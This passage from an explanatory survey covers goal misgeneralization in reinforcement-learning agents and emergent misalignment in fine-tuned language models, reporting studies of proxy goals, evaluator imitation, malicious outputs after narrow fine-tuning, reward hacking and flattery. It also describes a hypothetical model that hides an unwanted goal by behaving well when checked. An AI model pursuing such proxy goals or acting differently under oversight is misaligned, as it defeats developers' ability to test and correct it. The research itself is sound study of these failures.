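Pretraining appears steadier. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found mostly consistent behaviour with some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models' predictions for each token differed between seeds. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but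 smaller ones never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words, for which the training text contains less evidence. Neither result rules out large differences between seeds on a stress test of something the training text doesn't determine.

### When every run agrees

If models with equal test scores behave differently on a stress test, the pipeline is underspecified, but it may be underspecified even if they behave alike. In the epidemic example, a modeller who always starts gradient descent from *D* = 10 will get the same forecast every time only because of the starting point, since the case counts are compatible with many other forecasts.

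In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. A stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so each rule could score 100%. The rules disagree on strings like ")(", which has equal counts but doesn't nest properly, and the training data contained no such strings.

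All 60 one-layer transformers trained with weight decay learned to count, but two-layer transformers trained on the same strings leaned toward nesting, and three-layer ones varied widely. None of the LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, learned to count. The effect of the seed also varied widely, and in some configurations it changed accuracy on the distinguishing cases by more than 90 points. A developer who looked only at the 60 one-layer transformers would see every seed agree and might wrongly conclude that the data required counting.

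Seed variation therefore measures how evenly a training method is balanced between the functions that fit, not how many fit. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found the same pattern when they varied the training text of language models. Models trained on complex sentences learned a rule based on sentence structure, and models trained on simpler text learned one based on word order. For text in between, the rule depended on the seed. The agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level did so whatever their seed, which is probably another case where several functions fit and training picks the same one each time.

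A similar problem arises when people sample repeatedly from one finished model. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models incomplete task descriptions and sampled ten programs per description from each model. On one benchmark, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably for 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model. On these tasks, the model had settled on one reading of the description, and its programs did not show that other readings were possible.

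D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the seed underestimates the problem, and suggest that varying the initialization scheme, optimizer, batch size and learning rate would reveal many more near-optimal functions. A developer can also check whether a model could do equally well without a particular feature by removing that feature and retraining. In a preliminary experiment on the kidney-injury task, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. The near-optimal set therefore contained a function that ignored the time of day, so the original models didn't need to rely on it, even if every seed had produced a model that did. If the score had fallen, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the time of day might carry real information about the label, or retraining might have failed to find an equally good function without it.

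## How does a model learn the wrong goal from correct feedback?

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for some of its actions, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Even if every reward is correct, the agent can learn an unintended goal, because pursuing that goal may have earned about as much reward in training as pursuing the intended one.

### The coin at the end of the level

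CoinRun is the video game, described earlier, in which agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, whose layouts differed too much for an agent to succeed by memorizing moves. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

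During testing, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable place in each level. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so they measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, so they may have been slightly drawn to it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, making the coin invisible hardly changed the reward, so their agents must have collected nearly all their coins by accident.

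When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, their agents missed it far less often at test, and larger shares helped further. The change helped even though an agent that always reached the end would still collect the coin in at least 98% of these training levels, losing at most 0.2 points out of 10 on average by ignoring it. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, and their agents then found coins placed anywhere.

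Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for this kind of failure. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, and a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterward. If the training environment isn't varied enough, the agent tends to memorize moves and fail on new levels, which is ordinary overfitting.

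### Keys and chests

The proxy can be a place, as in CoinRun, or a colour, as in one of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built. It can also be a step on the way to the reward. In their keys-and-chests game, the agent walks through a maze and picks up any key it comes across. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, so its total is limited:

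chests opened ≤ the smaller of (keys collected) and (chests in the maze)

In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so each extra key let the agent open another chest. During testing, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay could only lower its time-discounted reward. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it is carrying.

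Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards. Collecting keys was still an imperfect proxy, because an agent that collected them but never went near a chest would have earned nothing.

### Losing the skill or losing the goal

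Shah and colleagues give the clearest contrast between the two ways an agent can fail in a new setting. They use another team's agent, which has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order it doesn't know at the start. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left. The agent was never rewarded for following as such.

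When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is capability misgeneralization. They then restored the view and replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert around the obstacles, collecting one negative reward after another, even though its inputs included its past rewards and so gave it the information it needed to notice the problem. This is goal misgeneralization, and it lowered the score far more. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1, while this one ended well below zero.

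### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues turn the contrast into a formula. Let *τ* be a trajectory, the record of where the agent went and what it did. They compare two explanations of it. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal *R*, and the other is that it was following some fixed policy *d*, a rule that gives an action for each observation without aiming at anything:

*p*_agent(*τ*) = sum over goals *R* of *P*(*τ* | *R*) × prior(*R*)

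*p*_device(*τ*) = sum over fixed policies *d* of *P*(*τ* | *d*) × prior(*d*)

The priors say how plausible each goal or policy was before anyone watched the agent. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average over its trajectories,

*p*_agent(*τ*) > *p*_device(*τ*)

They checked this on a small grid with four kinds of movement. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation:

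| Movement | −log *p*_agent | −log *p*_device | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula correctly classifies the wanderer as the only case of lost competence. It doesn't distinguish the second row from the fourth, so the definition also needs the condition on reward. This is an easy test, because the researchers scripted the movements to match the categories instead of taking them from trained networks. They also acknowledge that useful priors are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in complex environments. The diagnosis for CoinRun therefore depends on watching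 the agents and comparing them with the invisible-coin baseline.

Shah and colleagues avoid the sums and add a condition. They call a model capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the new setting:

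1. The model is capable of achieving the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition is the new one. Suppose the coin in a CoinRun level is on a ledge that the agent could reach only with a jump it never learned, and the agent runs to the end of the level. Its reward is low and its movement is goal-directed, so this is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, since the agent could not have got the coin whatever its goal was. That classification seems more useful for someone choosing a repair. But they set no fixed threshold for "quickly" and call their account of capability provisional.

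Their definition also covers systems that learn without reinforcement. More recent work, such as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps what the two definitions have in common.

### Nearly as good is enough

The wrong goal does not always fit all the training data. It roughly does in CoinRun, but Shah and colleagues give a counterexample with a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent moves around a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. It earns 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

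One set of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have collected apples. They still ate more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so their goal was between that one and the intended one. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

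The short episodes did contain enough information to tell the goals apart. The agents earned points for the apples they ate and never for picking up a shield. A careful learner could have worked out from those rewards that shields were only a means to an end. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have scored well in a 25-step episode, so training did little to correct that preference.

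Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and let *α* be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can cost the agent reward. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so

average reward lost in training ≤ *α* × 1 + (1 − *α*) × 0 = *α*

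Real training stops at an agent that is good but imperfect. If training accepts any agent whose average is within *ε* of the best possible, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, it can return an agent that pursues the proxy. That agent does badly in use if the levels that separate the goals are common there.

They also looked for the threshold in experiments, with values of *α* from 0.001% to 10%. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, and in their own version of keys and chests, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated it from the right one. In a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other tasks. (Some training methods seek out the separating levels and can make do with fewer.)

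Unlike the image classifiers that memorized cows on sand, these agents got newly generated levels in every batch, so they had little chance to memorize the exceptions. Instead, they left a small amount of reward uncollected.

A language model can also ignore information that separates the intended goal from a wrong one. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. The examples all fitted the rule "always ask something first", but the prompt ruled it out by stating that the computer gives the answer when it knows the values of all variables.

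### No separate test phase

In all these cases someone trained a model and then changed its situation. In Tree Gridworld, another game from Shah and colleagues, the agent changes the situation itself, and it never stops learning. It earns 1 point for each tree it chops on a grid that holds up to ten. New trees grow faster when more are standing:

chance of a new tree per step = 0.3 × log(1 + trees left) ÷ log(11), but at least one in a million

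The chance of a new tree appearing on each step is about 0.29 with nine trees standing and 0.09 with one. With none left, the agent can expect to wait a million steps for a new tree, so the best long-run strategy is to leave some standing.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped trees, so the grid stayed nearly full. At this stage chopping faster always earned more reward, so the rewards fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". Then the agent became good enough to strip the grid bare. It got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to spare the last few trees, and eventually it kept about six to nine standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back and the agent never recovered.

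Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as training data and the present moment as the test. A distribution shift can then come from the agent's own growing skill, and continual learning helps only if the first mistake leaves the agent something to learn from. The tree-chopping agent is a less clear case of goal misgeneralization than the others. It had hardly ever seen a nearly bare grid, so one could equally say that it didn't yet know how trees grow back. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on how quickly someone could have tuned the agent to chop sustainably just before the collapse.

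### What ambiguity proves

The same failure can occur in a system without a neural network. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns from Alice's past choices how to book flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it leaves at night, and searches for weights under which Alice always chose the highest-scoring flight. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features, but the assistant learns +1, −5 and +2.

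| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, taken | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First trip, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First trip, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip, taken | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip, rejected | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip, rejected | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice took each time. Now suppose the assistant must choose between a nonstop day flight that costs 4 and a nonstop night flight that costs 9. Alice's weights give these flights scores of −4 and −12, while the learned weights give them 4 and 11. The assistant therefore books the more expensive night flight, even though its training data contained no errors.

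Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are best for both. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a rival, and that in some new situation every policy that is best for the rival is very bad for the intended goal. If the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, it may return one that misgeneralizes.

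The proof uses an agent that pursues the rival goal optimally everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent also performs optimally on the intended goal throughout training, so the method may return it. In the new situation, it still pursues the rival goal and performs very badly on the intended one.

The lemma shows only that a model may learn the wrong goal, not how likely this is. It also relies heavily on the assumption that the method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well. A real method has an inductive bias, which could favor the intended goal or make the wrong one almost certain. The lemma also requires a stricter kind of ambiguity than most of the experiments have. In Monster Gridworld and in CoinRun with 2% random coins, the best policies for the two goals differ somewhere in training, so these cases need the argument about small losses instead.

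Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study honesty. They want to train an AI system to report what it believes, including about things people can't check. In their example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. If every label is right, the labels fit both the goal of predicting whether the code is correct and the goal of predicting what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. By the lemma, perfect feedback may still produce a model that imitates the evaluator. The careless annotator who saw only cows on grass and camels on sand created the same ambiguity.

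A companion theorem covers the case where an engineer makes predictable mistakes in training. Under some technical conditions, every fully capable agent then learns to imitate the evaluator, because honest answers would earn less reward. The data here is misspecified, rather than underspecified as in the other theorem.

### Is it only a spurious feature?

A sceptic could say that none of this requires talk of goals, because the right-hand end of the level predicted reward in training and then stopped predicting it, as a spurious feature does. Langosco and colleagues concede much of this. They compare the failure to a classifier's use of unreliable features and say that their CoinRun and maze environments are underspecified in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues. Shah and colleagues go further and include classifiers among their examples. One is the snow detector, and another is a chest X-ray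 classifier that was more likely to predict pneumonia in images from hospitals with sicker patients.

Both groups justify the separate name mainly by the consequences of the failure. An agent that has lost its skills does harm only by accident, but one that keeps them can use them to reach much worse states, as the sphere-visiting agent did on a small scale. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish the failures by what the shortcut replaces. In goal misgeneralization, the agent behaves as if a shortcut had replaced its reward function, and it may find quite new ways to obtain the shortcut reward.

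This makes the goal useful for prediction. A developer who knows that the agent relies on the coin's usual position can predict when it will fail, but one who knows that it is trying to get to the right-hand end can also predict that, on an unfamiliar level, it will find a way past the obstacles and finish at the right. Keys and chests is also awkward for the sceptic, because a key really does help to open a chest. Its connection with reward is causal, and fails only when keys are no longer scarce. The sceptic seems right that the failures have the same origin, but knowing the origin isn't enough to predict how much a competent agent can do after it has gone wrong.

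### Can behaviour identify a goal?

The other objection is that behaviour always fits more than one goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese in a maze. Its goal may be that piece, any cheese, or whatever would stop its hunger. Each description can be made more specific and still fit everything the mouse has done so far. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Even the sphere-visiting agent with the flipped view could be described as having the goal of sitting near the top of the map.

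Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that might have learned either to move right or to move to the wall at the end of the level. Both goals explain what the agents did, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agents reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

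The test also showed, unexpectedly, that two parts of the agent had learned different proxies. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A developer who inspected only the critic would therefore have misidentified the agent's goal.

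The wall test ruled out one rival account of the agent's goal, but many remain. Langosco and colleagues reply that showing a plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes. Shah and colleagues build the same answer into their definition, which lets several goals fit one behaviour and doesn't require the model to represent any of them internally. They also required each example to involve a non-trivial task that the model does almost perfectly, which is meant to exclude goals like sitting near the top of the map. These replies work for diagnosis, because a developer can establish that an agent misgeneralized without settling on a single description of the goal it pursued. The developer has to show that the agent could have achieved the intended goal, that it didn't, and that it was competently doing something else.

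Prediction is harder, because two descriptions that match so far may differ in the next situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that this can happen even when the goal is known. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. Suppose the patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model of the disease, the treatments would score 0.2 and 0.8, and under another, 0.8 and 0.4. Both models fit every observation from before the change, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

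In this example, an observer can use the observations to narrow the possible range of the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. That range still includes zero, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI would choose. In other cases the whole range lies on one side of zero, and the observer can rule a decision out. Bellot and colleagues show that this is more likely when the new condition was already common in the data. Their result assumes that the agent is competent and that its goal is known, so a developer who is also unsure of the goal can usually conclude less.

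The objection is strongest against a hypothetical model that Shah and colleagues describe, which pursues an unwanted goal and knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. During training it acts exactly as the intended model would. A wall that the agent could walk through worked as a test in CoinRun because that agent had no reason to behave differently when someone was checking. The hypothetical model would have a reason, so its good behaviour in any test it recognized would be little evidence about its goal.

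## What decides which of several fitting functions a model learns?

When several functions fit the training data, the training method's inductive bias settles which one the model learns. This helps a developer only if someone can say what the bias favors. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favor proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that turn up more often. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. It could succeed by looking for anything yellow or by looking for a line. They then put a yellow gem and a red line in the maze, and in 102 trials the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. (They left out trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.)

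### Colour, shape or a colour channel?

The agent seems to have preferred colour to shape, perhaps because it can read colour directly from the pixels but has to learn to recognize shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents, tested them on over 10 million episodes, and reached a different explanation in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

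The researchers first noticed that the comparison was uneven, because the agent saw a shrunken image of the maze in which a line was invisible about half the time but a gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew both objects in pure colours, put them in a 5×5 maze, and trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others went to the gem.

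The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either. An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem instead. When it has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, both are equally bright in that channel, and it can tell them apart only by shape. The same agent could therefore appear to choose by colour in the first test and by shape in the second.

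Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training 100 more agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between favouring a red line and favouring a green one, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for the green line over the red one explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. So the channel accounts for a good part of the apparent preference for colour, and which channel an agent used depended on its seed.

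Much of the rest is unexplained. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that the choice between them was often inexplicable.

### Goals learned in stages

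Many models train on one task after another, so an earlier task may affect what a model learns from a later one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young studied this with agents that searched a maze for an object of a particular colour and shape. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different red or black object. This gave 108 agents for the main analysis. They trained another 190 with distracting objects in the maze, for a total of 298.

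To measure the agents' learned preferences, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 objects, and the researchers tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs. Each agent's choices followed a consistent pattern, even though nothing in training determined how it should choose between two unfamiliar objects. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

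Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent that learned to pursue a red object of another shape before training on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

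### Predicting an agent from its training history

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training stages. It replaces the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with ten hidden ("latent") numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list *φ* with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.
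2. Compute the agent's value for the object as *v* = *φ* · *Sw*, where *w* is the list of hidden numbers. The table *S* sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features.
3. Convert values into choices. Between objects *a* and *b*, the chance of reaching *a* first is e^*v*ₐ ÷ (e^*v*ₐ + e^*v*_b + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate a training stage by changing *w* in 100 small steps, each of which raises *p* + *τh*(*p*). Here *p* is the chance of reaching the goal, and *h*(*p*) is a bonus for randomness that stops the goal's value from growing forever. A second stage starts with the *w* that the first one produced.
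5. Compare the predicted choices with those of real agents, and adjust *S*, *τ* and the starting value of *w* to reduce the mismatch.

The last step fits 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents. Making a prediction for a new agent then requires only a list of the goals and distracting objects in its training.

The simulation also explains why values spread and persist. Without distracting objects, training pushes the goal's value toward 1/*τ*. If all values start at zero, another object receives a share of this value:

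share = similarity of the object to the goal ÷ similarity of the goal to itself

The fitted table *S* determines the similarities. When the goal is a red cross, its similarity is 12.6 to itself, 7.9 to a blue cross and 3.7 to a red diamond. The blue cross therefore receives 63% of the goal's value and the red diamond 29%, so the agent should usually follow shape rather than color.

If the agent trains on a red diamond first, the same calculation gives a red cross 42% of the full value before the agent has trained on one. A second stage on the red cross then has to supply only the remaining 58%, so it changes the agent's value for crosses less. If the first goal was a blue diamond instead, it keeps about 91% of its value after the second stage, because it has little in common with a red cross.

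The method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when the researchers ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from agents used to fit the 57 numbers, but when the researchers hid a quarter of the training histories, the average mismatch between predicted and observed choices rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Uniform guessing scored 0.368. A version that used only the last training stage did much worse than the full method, at 0.204. One that used both stages but not their order scored 0.153 on the full data, so order matters little on average, though it can change the outcome when two goals share a feature.

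This is a strong result for a narrow setting. Every agent had the same type of network and ran in the same kind of maze. The researchers trained only one seed per history, so the study can't show how often changing the seed would overturn a prediction.

### Why the two maze results differ

Brown and Young connect the influence of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, but the agents that preferred the yellow gem were convolutional too, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. Image resolution also differed. The original mazes were up to 25 cells wide in an image 64 pixels wide, so cells in the largest mazes were less than three pixels wide, while Brown and Young drew each cell 16 pixels wide. Poor resolution would make shape harder to use, but it can't fully explain the difference either, because most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in the small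 maze, where the shapes were visible.

The choice of colours and shapes probably matters as well. Yellow occupies both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find it through the green channel and overlook a red object. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each occupy one channel. The strengths they fitted for individual colours and shapes also overlap: 8.9 for crosses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. As these strengths would suggest, the agent trained on a red diamond followed colour more than shape. It is therefore too general to say that networks prefer either shape or colour, and nobody has varied the differences between the two experiments one at a time.

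### Emergent misalignment

Language models are trained for far longer than these agents, and a short final stage can change them in surprising ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human eradication.

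The effect varied with the questions asked. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone didn't determine what the model learned.

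Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not produce it. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money fast. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

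### Is the broad lesson easier to learn?

At least two functions fit the insecure-code examples. A narrow one writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, while a broad one behaves maliciously on many subjects. Soligo and colleagues compared such solutions in 2026. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they looked for ways of fine-tuning that avoid broad misalignment by adding a training penalty based on the difference between two sets of predictions. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their findings that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, has a lower loss, and matters more for predicting the text on which the model originally trained. On this account, the examples permit the narrow function, but ordinary training finds the broad one more easily.

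In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a better solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each update). No run clearly improved behaviour outside financial advice without a higher training loss. Across their other experiments, misalignment usually grew as training loss fell. These results agree with Soligo and colleagues' account but are weaker evidence for it, because the different schedules may all have led to the same solution.

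Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training whatever the examples contain, so part of the broad change may be forgetting.

The rest of the training data also affects which function a model learns. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on an even mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. A plausible reason is that the chat examples contradicted the broad function, so it no longer fitted all the data. Earlier training also matters, at least in a small artificial setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how often a model had seen the unwanted behaviour in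 pretraining. This exposure seemed to affect how far the behaviour later spread when the task was hard, but had little effect when it was easy.

### Two hundred questions about economics

The training data does not have to be harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. The answers were dry, factually defensible and confined to economics. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set.

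Each model shifted toward the political leaning of its training answers, right or left, on criminal justice, the environment and other topics far from those it was trained on. Even answers about holidays and food shifted, but answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. A multiple-choice test that needed no AI judge showed the same pattern. Accuracy on school mathematics problems changed by at most one percentage point, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3, a smaller open model.

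A shift in ideology doesn't fully explain the results. Training on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right, perhaps because GPT-4.1 had started somewhat to the left. The researchers also used two sets of leading questions, one meant to draw out extreme right-wing views and the other extreme left-wing views. After training on right-leaning economics, the model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the first set and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the second. A model that had only adopted right-wing views should not have become more extreme on the left-wing set, so this one had probably also become more willing to go along with leading questions.

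Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data helped less reliably than in *Activation Oracles*. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly on all ten political topics, while the right-leaning model did so on only two.

### Has the model adopted a persona?

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas, the different kinds of speaker that a language model can imitate. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks the activity into about 2.1 million features. One of the features that grew most active resembled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models improved their behavior. In this account, training on bad advice changes the model's behavior elsewhere because the model infers what kind of speaker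 would give such advice and imitates that speaker everywhere.

Nadaf reports a more direct test on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any fine-tuning, he compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a speaker as reckless or as careful, keeping the speaker's words identical, and identified a small set of directions from the difference. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the blocking also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the training data taught, so it may have prevented broad misalignment only by stopping the model from learning what the data taught.

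Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Rewriting medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. A change of persona should not depend so heavily on format. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a direction associated with misalignment. Removing a direction taken from the same model lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

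Their other argument is that fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that resembled their training data, while models instructed to act evil did not consistently do so. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches on one evil character for every conversation. It doesn't rule out a persona that appears more strongly in some conversations than in others, and Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as still contested.

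*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how the spread of a trained behaviour relates to the default persona, the helpful assistant a model presents when nobody tells it to be anything else. The researchers fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including flattery, reward hacking and mentioning goblins. They trained each model under one of 15 system prompts and measured how far the behaviour spread to the other prompts. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The further a prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one family of models and 0.59 in the other.

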